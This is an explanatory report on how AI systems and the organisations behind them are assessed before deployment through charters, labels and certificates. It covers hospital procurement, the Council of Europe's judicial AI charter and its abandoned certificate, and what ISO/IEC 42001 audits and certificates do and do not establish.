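# Frameworks, charters, labels and certificates for evaluating AI systems before deployment

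## What frameworks, charters, labels and certificates each establish

Before an organisation starts using an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone can check the system, or the people behind it, against written criteria and vouch for the result. Companies, governments and standards bodies have created many tools for this. Most are voluntary, although some laws now require a check. These tools matter most when the deployer (the party that uses a system in its own work) did not build the system and has to rely on the provider (the party that developed the system or put it on the market) for information about how it behaves.

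A reference framework is an organised set of criteria for assessing a system or an organisation. A standard is a reference framework that a recognised standards body has adopted. A charter is a public statement of principles that its signatories promise to follow, usually without anyone checking that they do. A label is a short public mark or rating that sums up an assessment for buyers or users. A certificate is a written statement by an outside body that a named object meets named requirements, for a stated scope and period.

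RAND Europe, a research institute, reviewed voluntary AI schemes in a study for Microsoft. It mainly distinguished marks that an assessor awards for meeting criteria, generally after an audit, from statements of principle that organisations are expected to follow. Many of the schemes were not yet widely accepted, and the researchers warned that having too many could reduce trust.

### What a hospital would learn from each

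A hospital that wants software to rank patients by urgency can already buy it. Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*, for example, analyses adults' head CT scans and flags suspected bleeding inside the skull so that specialists can look at those scans sooner.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, brought 15 health systems together to compare how they evaluate AI before buying it. According to CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), they reported spending between two weeks and two months on a single product, with much of that time spent chasing vendors for missing documents. They asked similar questions about how the vendor validated the model, what its limitations are, and what happens if its performance changes. CHAI has an interest in the findings because it runs a public registry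 meant to solve the problem they describe, but any careful buyer would ask these questions.

Suppose the vendor has signed a charter that promises fair treatment of patients and human oversight. The hospital learns that the vendor's managers were willing to commit themselves publicly, and it can cite that commitment to them later. It learns nothing about the software, because the vendor could sign without anyone running it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) calls it "ethics washing" when companies proclaim such principles but do not enforce them in their own products. The hospital can't tell from a charter alone whether the vendor is doing this.

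A vendor's staff might go through the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, a voluntary structure for managing AI risks, and write down how they deal with each point. A hospital considering the system can then see which answers lack detail. Comparing two vendors this way is harder. Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that high-level frameworks and laws may call for a fairness assessment without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools. Two vendors could both complete the fairness section honestly but use different tests, which would produce results that can't be compared. A completed framework also doesn't show, by itself, that anyone outside the company has looked at the answers.

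The model card in CHAI's registry is the closest thing to a label here, and CHAI compares it to the nutrition label on food. Aidoc's *CHAI Applied Model Card* lists the software's version (ICH-02-RT), release date (May 2022), regulatory status and intended use. A buyer can read it in minutes and compare it with another vendor's card in the same format. However, developers submit the cards themselves, and CHAI states that the registry does not certify products. Other labels are based on an outside assessment, and a hospital cannot tell from a label's appearance which kind it has.

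If the triage software were certified, an outside body would vouch for the result. What the hospital gains from that depends on the requirements. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance to sell medical software illustrates this, although it is a regulator's decision and not strictly a certificate. In Innolitics' copy of the summary for Aidoc's BriefCase software, the acceptance criteria were at least 80% for both sensitivity (the share of true cases that the software flags) and specificity (the share of negative scans that it leaves unflagged). The software scored 96.15% for sensitivity and 94.83% for specificity. A bare statement of conformity would record only that it had passed, and a program that missed one true case in five would have passed too. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 90.44% to 98.94%, which suggests that the test included only about a hundred positive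 scans.

A certificate can also cover the hospital that uses an AI system rather than the system itself. In 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. It covers five areas, including governance, data management and the reduction of risk and bias. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, it does not validate individual products or tools. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, was the first health system to earn it, after a review of how it manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. The certificate gives patients there some reason to think that someone is overseeing the software, but a second hospital that buys the same triage program because Hackensack Meridian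 uses it has no certificate for the program itself.

### Seven questions to ask of any scheme

People usually misread a mark because they leave one of the following questions unanswered. Much of the vocabulary comes from the standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). Conformity assessment means any procedure that shows whether stated requirements are met, whoever carries it out.

1. What object does the scheme assess? It may be an organisation, a process, a system or a model. In AI the last two come apart easily. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* treats the full system as the models, the technical infrastructure and the personnel in the workflow, so a good model can still sit inside a bad system.
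2. Against which requirements? ISO/IEC allow these to be detailed or general. "At least 80% sensitivity" is a requirement, and so is "an appropriate governance structure", which leaves far more to the assessor's judgement.
3. On what evidence? An assessor may read documents, interview staff or test the software. Access ranges from relevant documents alone to the inner workings of the system, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), and assessors often struggle to get what they need because firms fear for their commercial secrets.
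4. Who assesses, and who vouches? Cihon and colleagues separate the assessor, who examines the object, from the certifier, who issues the certificate. One body may do both. A third party, the scheme owner, may have written the rules.
5. For what scope? Aidoc's card covers adults and head scans without contrast dye. It gives no support for using the software on children.
6. For how long? A certificate describes an object at one date. Surveillance, in the ISO/IEC sense, means repeating the assessment systematically so that the statement stays valid. For software the version number matters as much as the expiry date.
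7. What happens on failure? The issuing body can suspend a certificate for a time or withdraw it. A buyer who has suffered harm should not expect more than that from the certificate itself, since ISO/IEC note that such a statement gives no contractual or other legal guarantee.

### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

The fourth question has three standard answers. In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product. An assessment by a consultant whom the maker hires and controls is still first-party, though the maker may not say so in its brochure. In a second-party assessment, the customer examines the product, as when the hospital runs triage software on its own past scans or pays a laboratory to do so. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product.

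ISO/IEC use "certification" only for a third party's statement and call the maker's own statement a "declaration". Their standard lists regulators that protect consumers as second parties because these regulators represent users' interests. On that reading, FDA clearance is a second-party assessment.

An independent assessor may still lack competence, so accreditation bodies check the assessors. Suppose a software company wants a certificate for its AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records it uses to run its AI work. A certification body audits the company against the relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and issues the certificate. An accreditation body examines the certification body and formally recognises that it is competent and impartial for that kind of work. In the United Kingdom, the accreditation body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. In 2025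 it was taking certification bodies through a pilot for ISO/IEC 42001, with 12 more organisations in a second group.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) is the international association above the national bodies. It took over that role on 1 January 2026 from two older organisations, one for laboratories and one for certification bodies, and launched its own mutual recognition arrangement. There is no higher authority, and representatives of member bodies usually examine other members, a method called peer assessment.

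"Accredited" does not always imply government backing, because an accreditation body may draw its authority from government, contracts or market acceptance. Usage also varies. American hospitals call themselves accredited when the Joint Commission approves them, whereas in the ISO/IEC vocabulary only assessors are accredited.

### Why anyone wants a certificate

All this costs money, and much of it is voluntary. The usual explanation for why sellers do it comes from an economics paper, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers know whether a car is good but buyers don't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale drops.

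In the paper's numerical example, this stops all trade. Let the quality *x* of the cars be spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner and all of them ought to be sold. But at a price *p* (up to 2), owners offer only the cars with quality *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. A higher price brings out better cars, but the average car is still worth less to a buyer than the price. Buyers therefore refuse to buy, and the two sides together lose an average gain of half a unit per car.

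Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem: guarantees, brand names, chains, and the licensing and certification of skilled workers. Stahl and Strausz (2017) trace the demand for independent certifiers to the same problem, in which sellers know the quality of what they sell but cannot credibly convey it. A mark helps only if bad sellers find it hard to get. Akerlof also noted that such institutions can concentrate power in a few hands.

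A hospital buying AI software is better placed than the car buyer in one respect, since it can try the software before it pays. But Cihon and colleagues name two kinds of quality that a trial will not reveal. Credence attributes show up only over many observations or at great expense. For example, triage software may rank one group of patients too low, and a single hospital may see too few cases to notice. Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly the vendor tested the product, concern how it was made, so outsiders cannot see them however long they watch. An outside assessor can pool data to check credence attributes and go inside the company to check Potemkin attributes.

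The same paper describes two ways certification can fail. In what it calls symbol-substance decoupling, a product is certified without meeting the standard, as when triage software receives a certificate it doesn't qualify for. The paper's remedies for this, drawn from management research, are repeated assessment and assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on what the applicant provides. In means-ends decoupling, the software meets the standard, but the standard measures the wrong thing. For example, a hospital could buy a program with certified accuracy on clear-cut scans and find that urgent patients wait just as long.

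The best evidence that certificates can work comes from outside AI. Studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, found that certified companies more often had real environmental practices, and that companies with those practices performed better. These findings are correlations, and Cihon and colleagues also cite research in which firms with higher revenues adopted standards more thoroughly, so certification may partly reflect which firms could already afford to do well.

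A 2021 review of certification found little evidence specific to AI. It covered seven AI programmes and proposals, and rated self-certification by the maker as highly feasible but weak at ensuring that the certificate reflects actual practice. For third-party certification of AI systems, the discussion rates this assurance "medium", while the summary table rates it "high". The ratings are the authors' judgement, based on public documents and three interviews. Malta had launched a government certification programme in 2020, but no one had yet applied to it.

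*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says that voluntary certification could help buyers navigate the market if it were rigorous and independent enough. It calls mandatory certification for all AI systems impractical, and reports a concern that requiring certification before release would protect large established companies from newcomers.

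### Why certification tends to come late

In other industries, certification was "consistently one of the final governance elements to mature", according to *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government unit. CDEI based this finding on interviews in early 2023 with experts from fields that included cybersecurity, aerospace, nuclear safety, sustainability and medical devices, and did not measure it. The finding is plausible because a certifier needs a standard to certify against and an agreed method of testing. Many AI standards were still drafts in 2023. Agarwal and Nene's scheme follows the same order, running from laws through standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools to certification, with each layer depending on the ones before it.

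In its interviews, CDEI also found that some sustainability labels had failed because consumers did not recognise them. In cybersecurity, it found that more detailed certificates may lapse sooner, because products made of many software components keep changing. This is awkward for AI, where the hospital would like a certificate that is both detailed and long-lasting. CDEI argued for discussing certification early so that it could develop alongside the standards.

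Two years later the UK government looked at how to raise the quality of firms that sell AI assurance, meaning services that measure and communicate how trustworthy AI systems are. It considered certifying the firms' methods and accrediting the firms, but judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of either. It warned that certifying a method too soon could suggest a consensus that does not exist. It chose to start with the people who provide assurance, through a code of ethics and a skills framework, and BCS, the chartered institute for IT, now leads the consortium responsible for both. The government's roadmap did not cover the certification of AI products. For assurance firms, the government thought accredited certification of their management systems might be the most feasible near-term option, because the market is so new and its services so varied that general requirements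 for firms' practices and skills would be hard to write.

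## The Council of Europe's charter for AI in courts and the certificate planned from it

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, that had 47 member states in 2018. Its commission on courts, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), tried to create a certificate based on an ethical charter when hardly any technical standards for AI existed. It produced a questionnaire that courts fill in themselves instead.

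### Five principles

CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) covers tools that process judicial decisions and data, such as search engines for case law and software that predicts how a case will end. It addresses the companies that build these tools as well as the public authorities that regulate or use them. It has five principles:

1. Respect for fundamental rights. The design and use of a tool must be compatible with human rights, including access to a judge and a fair trial.
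2. Non-discrimination. A tool must not create or worsen discrimination between individuals or groups.
3. Quality and security. Court data must come from certified sources and stay unaltered, people from several disciplines should help design the models, and the models must run in a secure environment.
4. Transparency, impartiality and fairness. Outsiders must be able to understand how a tool processes data, and to audit it.
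5. User control. Judges can depart from a tool's result. People whose cases AI has processed must be told so, and they can object and have a court hear the case directly.

CEPEJ asks builders and users to review their own practice regularly and, where they have not implemented a principle, to explain why and attach an action plan. They do not have to prove that they follow the charter, but its introduction calls for "an external and independent expert assessment", and the text on the fourth principle suggests that public authorities could grant certificates and review them regularly.

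A year later CEPEJ offered a consultant a fee of 2,500 euros to study whether it could issue such a certificate itself. The terms of reference, CEPEJ's *Preliminary Feasibility Study on the Possible Establishment of a Mechanism to Certify* (2019), acknowledged that the charter recommends "human rights by design" but does not specify what that implies.

### Turning principles into indicators

Matthieu Quiniou, a Paris barrister and academic, wrote the study, *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services* (2020). He looked for indicators that were "operational, objective and verifiable". The table below lists those he proposed for non-discrimination and user control, with his checks. The last column, which is not his, shows whether a system could fail.

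| Principle | Indicator | Proposed check | Could a system fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | The data contain no tags linked to sensitive facts about the parties, such as home address, income or family situation | Read the data sets | Yes |
| Non-discrimination | Results do not depend on such facts | Change one detail at a time and compare the results | Only once someone sets a tolerance |
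| Non-discrimination | Users can ask for the removal of a tag | Look for the request form | Yes, if there is no form |
| Non-discrimination (systems under public control) | Mechanisms guarantee that the processing is necessary and proportionate | Read the operator's own impact assessment and the letter appointing an AI officer | Only if the papers are missing |
| User control | Users have a helpline, guides, tutorials and training | Look for them | Yes, if they are missing |
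| User control | The interface is intuitive and ergonomic | Look at the interface and try it | No, this restates the principle |
| User control | The defendant knows that AI is in use | Look for a banner that the defendant must click | Yes |
| User control | The defendant can opt out | Find the consent mechanism and check that the case really goes to an ordinary court | Yes |

The opt-out check is the best of these because the assessor checks whether a refusal takes effect. A system that displays the right banner but leaves the case in the automated queue would fail.

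The second row describes A/B testing, in which an assessor runs the same query twice with one detail changed, such as the surname. This could catch unintended discrimination. But Quiniou did not say how many pairs to run or how much two sets of results may differ, so two honest assessors could test the same search engine and disagree about whether it passed.

Checking the data sets for forbidden tags is easier, but it may be the wrong test. Quiniou himself noted that software can infer a person's origin from a surname, and that removing sensitive data may create biases of its own. Some sensitive facts also belong in a judgment, such as a defendant's health, which may be a mitigating circumstance.

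The fourth row is the weakest. It makes an exception for systems under public control, including the tools a ministry would give its judges. The assessor receives a letter of appointment and a report from the system's operator instead of the data inspection and the A/B test. "Necessary and proportionate" just restates the legal principle, and the operator decides whether it has complied.

The study handles human rights by design no better. In its summary table, the criterion is "No human rights violation", and the evidence is a report explaining how the designers took rights into account.

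For user control, Quiniou suggested testing the guides and tutorials on "average" users and measuring whether they had the desired effect. This would make a vague requirement measurable, though he did not say how many users would have to succeed.

### Five candidates for the assessor

Quiniou then set out five options for who would assess the software. The cheapest was self-assessment by its publisher, which he thought would make publishers more vigilant but would not be enough for courts, particularly if the certificate were mandatory.

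CEPEJ, or an institute attached to the Council of Europe, could do the work instead. The model for this was the Council's directorate for the quality of medicines, which sets binding quality requirements and employs some 400 people. Direct control would keep assessments close to the spirit of the charter and make it easier to limit lobbying by companies. It would also cost more, although application fees could cover the extra expense. He proposed a staff of four or five for the preparatory phase.

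The third candidate was "approved bodies", as the English text calls them. The French version, *Mise en place éventuelle d'un mécanisme de certification des outils et services* (2020), calls them *organismes notifiés*, or notified bodies, the EU law term for certification bodies that member states designate to assess products. They already know how to certify and could start sooner. Quiniou worried that a voluntary certificate from them would carry less prestige, and that they would gain discretion over questions of fundamental rights.

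The fourth was a software plug-in that would monitor a certified system continuously, because software that learns from data can change after the assessment. Quiniou thought that only fixed elements, such as the data sources or the initial learning model, could receive a lasting certificate. But the plug-in did not exist, and CEPEJ would have needed a long time to show that it worked.

The last option, which he called pragmatic, was a mixture. The publisher would write an impact assessment, approved bodies would check technical matters such as security, and CEPEJ would concentrate on human rights and discrimination. The plug-in could come later. Each would handle the part it knows best, but the human rights part would still depend on the indicators above, including the ones that restate the principle.

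### The risks he named

Quiniou considered the risk of obsolescence limited because he had built the indicators on the distinction between systems that follow rules written by a designer and systems that learn from data, a distinction he regarded as fixed. He made exceptions for radically new technologies and advances such as quantum computing. Three years later, CEPEJ was warning courts about generative AI that invents legal provisions. Generative AI also learns from data, so the distinction still broadly held, but none of his indicators would have caught this new kind of failure.

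Another risk was a complaint at the World Trade Organization that the certificate was a barrier to trade. He rated this risk as particularly low because an intergovernmental body would issue the certificate for a legitimate purpose. He also pointed to the EU's Ecolabel for environmentally better products, against which a complaint would be unlikely to succeed because the label is voluntary. However, he thought a mandatory certificate more appropriate for courts, which weakens the comparison.

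Certification might partly relieve a company of liability if it had acted in good faith. CEPEJ and the Council of Europe would bear institutional and moral responsibility for certifying a flawed platform, and could also face claims for refusing to certify one. If the plug-in malfunctioned, a system could drift out of compliance while still showing a valid certificate, which would undermine any decision that judges had made with the system's help.

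Quiniou mostly saw rival schemes as chances to cooperate. Malta, Denmark and the engineering association IEEE were working on ethical labels or standards for AI, but none focused mainly on courts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was considering compulsory checks for high-risk AI, including in the judiciary, and he thought this project and the Council of Europe's could converge.

### How the certificate was dropped

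In February 2021 CEPEJ's working group compared three ways of putting the charter into practice. It could spread the text through translations and training, write technical guidelines for self-evaluation, or certify products. CEPEJ's *Meeting Report* (2021) records that the group found the first two useful but "not sufficient", and chose certification. It planned to begin with a simple label, based on what an assessor could see in the interface or read in the project owner's statements and reports. A more demanding certificate might follow a trial period.

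Then the European Commission proposed the regulation that became the EU's AI Act. CEPEJ's *Draft agenda* (2021) for its June meeting asked member states whether CEPEJ was competent to run such a scheme. At that meeting, CEPEJ postponed its decision to December so that the working group could refine the plan in light of talks with the Commission.

The revised roadmap, CEPEJ (2021), recommended five other actions "instead of further pursuing a fully-fledged labelling initiative": an assessment tool, a pilot project, an advisory board of five experts, a public register of AI systems used in courts, and training. CEPEJ doubted the added value and sustainability of a separate label because the EU proposal would make certification compulsory for high-risk AI in justice, and the Council of Europe was exploring its own binding legal instrument.

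The doubt was reasonable, because a company that must pass an EU assessment has little reason to pay for a second one. But the EU had only 27 of the Council of Europe's 47 members, and courts in the other 20 could not rely on EU law to ensure that their AI systems were checked. CEPEJ was also now relying largely on guidelines and training, which its working group had judged insufficient ten months earlier. The roadmap still allowed for a label of conformity with the charter, for programs that had gone through the assessment tool and whose documentation had been published, but the tool CEPEJ went on to adopt has no procedure for awarding one.

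### The questionnaire that replaced it

CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), adopted in December 2023 and revised in June 2025, consists of 29 questions, mostly yes-or-no, arranged under the charter's five principles. A court's purchasing manager or IT manager answers them, ideally before the court buys or builds a system. A court can also require a supplier to complete the form as part of a bid and hold the supplier to its answers. The tool has no score or pass mark. Some answers trigger the advice "you should reconsider deploying this AI system", and CEPEJ recommends that a supervisory group discuss the completed form.

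A court gets a warning if it has no procedure for storing its data securely, but not if it offers people no human alternative to an automated service, even though the charter gives them the right to object and go before a court. Under the 2020 study's proposal, an assessor would have tested whether people could use that right in practice.

*Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* (Quiniou, 2025) describes the results of trials by courts in four countries in 2024. Spain and Estonia assessed systems that transcribe speech, France assessed software that removes names from published rulings, and Italy assessed GIADA 2, which assigns criminal cases. Participants had no trouble with the tool and found it a useful complement to earlier checks. However, all four systems were low-risk and already in use or close to it, so nobody tried the tool on software that predicts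 outcomes or supports decisions. Quiniou also helped write the tool, so the evaluation was not independent.

In its self-assessment, the French court reported that its software had masked foreign place names less reliably than French ones, which could disadvantage people living abroad, and that its staff had corrected this. The Estonian respondent said no one had audited the model for bias, but identified a possible weakness with some dialects.

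Italy's answers on CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool* (2023) show the tool's limits. They record bias audits by the court's own team and by the supplier, but none by an independent auditor. They also state that GIADA 2 is unlikely to process sensitive personal data, which is surprising for software that draws on a criminal case management system. An outside assessor would probably have asked about that. The respondent ticked "no" when asked whether users receive a clear indication that AI is in use. The form advises providing one before deployment, but no one is responsible for checking whether the court did, and the pilot report's summary of the Italian answers omits this.

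The pilot exposed a fault in the form. Question 21 of the 2023 version asked whether the source code was auditable and whether a trade secret was likely to hinder an audit, but gave only one pair of boxes for both. Italy ticked "yes", which could have meant that the code was auditable or that an audit was likely to be hindered. After the Italian participants asked for clearer wording, CEPEJ rewrote the item to ask only one question.

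Courts therefore do without the outside assessor, the prescribed tests and the decision open to later suspension or withdrawal that the certificate would have provided. The form is easy to use and several courts have completed it, whereas no one ever applied for the certificate. The form also includes questions about bias audits for every system, so the study's exception for publicly controlled software no longer applies.

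### Why nobody can fail a charter

The Italian answer about informing users illustrates a general weakness of charters. CEPEJ's charter requires that users be clearly informed when AI has processed a case. Whether GIADA 2 breaches this requirement depends on whether "user" means the court's staff or the defendant, what counts as clear, and who decides. The charter does not settle these questions, so no one can fail it. Even where an organisation plainly has not implemented a principle, the charter calls only for an explanation and a plan.

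The usual reply, which has some merit, is that a charter supplies the values from which others later build criteria. Quiniou derived directly from the charter's fifth principle a check that a defendant's refusal leads to a hearing before an ordinary court. A general software standard is unlikely to have required this. He also observed that standards committees include very few lawyers and academics, so without a charter their members might never have raised the issue.

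But values alone do not set thresholds. Suppose CEPEJ had required a search engine to return the same first ten rulings in at least 990 of 1,000 pairs of searches that differ only in a party's surname. A search engine could fail that test, and a court could use it to compare two products. The principle of non-discrimination explains why surnames should not matter, but not why the threshold should be 990 rather than 950 or 999. Someone has to choose the number and defend it to the companies whose products fall short, and CEPEJ stopped before doing so.

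## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for organisations that build or use AI

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor checks how an organisation manages its AI work, and the certification body can refuse or withdraw the certificate. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on bias. CEPEJ set no such threshold either, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not need one because it does not certify AI systems. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so a software company and the hospital it supplies could each hold a certificate.

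### What the standard requires

Suppose a company that makes triage software wants the certificate. It first decides the scope of its management system. If the system covers only part of a larger entity, ISO/IEC (2023) define "organisation" as that part, so the company can certify the team behind its triage software and leave out the team behind its billing software. It must put the scope in writing and take into account what its AI systems are for and whether it develops, provides or uses them. Top management then adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet the applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system.

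The company then carries out two assessments. In the risk assessment, it looks for anything that could keep it from meeting its AI objectives, such as a new type of scanner whose images differ from those in the training data. In the impact assessment, it follows a formal, documented process to identify, evaluate and address the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and society, including patients whose bleeds the software misses.

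The company then chooses its controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, such as a rule that a radiologist must try out each new version before release. The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, counts 38 reference controls in Annex A of the standard. The largest group covers the life cycle of AI systems. The company may leave some out and add its own. It lists its controls in a statement of applicability, which justifies each inclusion or exclusion. Two certified companies may have excluded different controls, so a buyer learns more from this statement than from the certificate.

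Once the management system is running, the company has to audit itself, using its own staff or outsiders acting for it. Top management reviews the results. When someone finds a nonconformity (an unmet requirement), the company must remove the cause so that the problem does not recur.

ISO/IEC avoid specific guidance on how to run these processes, and let organisations combine other frameworks with their own experience. The same standard can therefore suit both a hospital and a model developer. But as with NIST's framework, two companies may measure the same risk in different ways.

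### From the first audit to renewal

Auditors follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces requirements from both.

In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. They warn the company about anything that could later count as a nonconformity.

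In stage 2, the auditors have to establish that the management system works and that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch people at work and read records. They see only a sample of the evidence, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so.

If the auditors find a major nonconformity, the company must correct it, and the certification body must verify the correction before granting the certificate. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2 of the audit, it must repeat that stage. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have taken part in the audit.

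The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors carry out surveillance audits in the first and second years, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. They need not re-examine everything, but each time they look at complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and the company's internal audits and management reviews. If the lead auditor is satisfied, the certification body can usually keep the certificate in force without a further independent review. In the third year, before the certificate expires, auditors examine the whole management system again. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate for four AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

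A company that seriously or persistently fails the requirements, or does not allow the yearly audits, faces suspension of its certificate, usually for six months at most. If the company still hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

Between audits, the company must report anything that may affect its management system. The examples in the rules include changes of ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major processes, but not a new version of a model. The maker of the triage software could replace its model a week after an audit, and the auditors might not learn of the change for a year.

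### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for auditors

ISO/IEC (2025) published these additional rules in July 2025, a year and a half after the standard they support. AWS already held its certificate, and Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, had announced one that January.

Many of the rules concern auditors' competence. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems. Auditors must also have audited other management systems. For up to two years after 2025, lead auditors may count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits, presumably because so few people had done AI audits.

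Other rules protect the certification body's independence. It may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification audit. Outside consultants may help clients. One consultancy, E Com Security Solutions, advertises a service that runs from the first assessment to support during both audit stages, "typically completed within 2 weeks", and claims that every client has passed at the first attempt. These are advertising claims, but a company that had built its management system in two weeks would have very few records for an auditor to sample.

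Before the audit, the client must tell the certification body what information it will not show, which may include source code and raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can audit properly without that information. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. A certificate therefore does not prove that anyone outside the company has seen the code, and it need not mention what the client withheld.

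The final draft of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) appears to base the length of an audit on the number of people who work on the AI life cycle, and then adjust it for other factors. Unless the adjustments are large, a small team whose model affects millions of people would get a shorter audit than a large team with a harmless model.

### What one developer's certificate covers

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company, sells software that automates business processes, and builds some of its own models. The *Certificate of Registration* (2025) from A-LIGN, a certification body, covers the management system behind all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers. The scope includes the company's own models, its AI agents and the language models it obtains from other firms through services such as Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex. The certificate is valid from 21 October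 2025 to 21 October 2028.

Suppose a customer uses one of these agents, which relies on an OpenAI model, to process invoices. The customer may conclude that, in October 2025, an outside body was satisfied with how Automation Anywhere managed its AI work, including its use of other firms' models. The customer also knows it can complain to A-LIGN, which under the general rules would have to consider whether the management system was working and pass any valid complaint on to the company.

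The customer cannot conclude from the certificate that the agent reads invoices correctly, because it contains no test results and names no model version. A-LIGN also states that the certificate does not imply that the company's products, processes or services are certified. The certificate gives no assurance about how OpenAI trained the model. It may not apply to a customer who runs the software on its own servers, because the scope refers to cloud accounts that Automation Anywhere manages. A-LIGN cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability without reproducing it, so the customer would have to ask Automation Anywhere which controls it left out.

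Companies are often less careful than A-LIGN when they announce a certificate. In *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, Elmer (2025) writes that the certification validates that the software company's "AI capabilities meet rigorous standards", though a footnote limits it to the management system. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist first refer to the management system for IBM's Granite language models, but then write that the certification applies to the models. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* later described the models themselves as "ISO 42001 certified".

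Anthropic said its certificate independently validated its risk management framework, which is closer to what an auditor checks. But the company listed testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements, and a reader could mistake this for a finding about Claude's behaviour.

The general rules forbid a certified company to imply that the certification body has certified a product, and they require the body to act against misleading references. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certification does not extend to the company's customers either. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* states that organisations using AWS services are not "automatically certified by association".

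### LNE's certificate for the development process

LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, was certifying AI development before ISO/IEC 42001 existed. According to the news site ActuIA, it worked on its scheme for a year with companies including Orange, Thales, Michelin and Axionable, and set the launch for July 2021. Axionable, an AI services company with 50 employees, was the first to be certified. Companies commonly help write the standards that affect them, but Axionable's certification is little evidence of how demanding the requirements are, because it helped write them.

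The LNE certificate's requirements cover how a machine-learning function is designed, developed, evaluated and maintained once in use. agrifoodTEF's *LNE certification of AI processes*, a service listing for the farm and food sector, describes the certificate as voluntary and open to all industries. The certificate is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001, since a hospital that only uses AI would have no development process to certify.

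The audit steps are similar. LNE's *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a leaflet from March 2024, lists a document review, an initial audit, a reading committee and a decision. Follow-up audits take place after 12 and 24 months, and a renewal audit after three years.

LNE now also issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. At the end of 2025 it still offered its process certificate and recommended taking the two together. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* says the process certificate reliably demonstrates the levels of performance, robustness, ethics and explainability that AI products achieve. This seems to conflict with ActuIA's account that LNE verifies how a company works, not the results it obtains. A company could use an excellent method to evaluate its model and accurately record a poor score. LNE also tests AI systems and had carried out more than 950 such evaluations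 by 2024, but a process certificate does not imply that LNE has tested the company's system.

LNE also offers technical help and a practice audit to organisations preparing for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certification body to check whether a client is ready, but not to give company-specific advice or do the client's internal audit. Whether LNE's offer complies with the standard depends on what its staff tell the client afterwards.

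### Can a well-run organisation build a bad system?

The table compares the three kinds of certificate. The product example is hypothetical.

| Object | Example | What the assessor wants to know | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | Does the company manage its AI risks and follow its own rules? | The company has set itself a low target |
| Process | LNE's process certificate | Does the company design, develop, evaluate and maintain its machine-learning functions as required? | The method is sound, but a particular model performs badly |
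| Product | Triage software with a minimum sensitivity | Does this version reach the required figure? | The company ignores reports of errors after the sale |

Critics can object that ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies set themselves low targets. Suppose the maker of the triage software decides that catching 70% of bleeds is acceptable, documents the risk and meets its target every month. An auditor could object if the risk assessment overlooked missed bleeds or the company had no controls for them. But the auditor would have little basis for rejecting the 70% target, because the company sets its own objectives and the audit checks whether it has achieved them. Under the general rules, such an audit is also not a check of legal compliance. A dishonest company can do worse than set a low target, as when a French breast-implant maker used unapproved silicone while holding an approved quality system.

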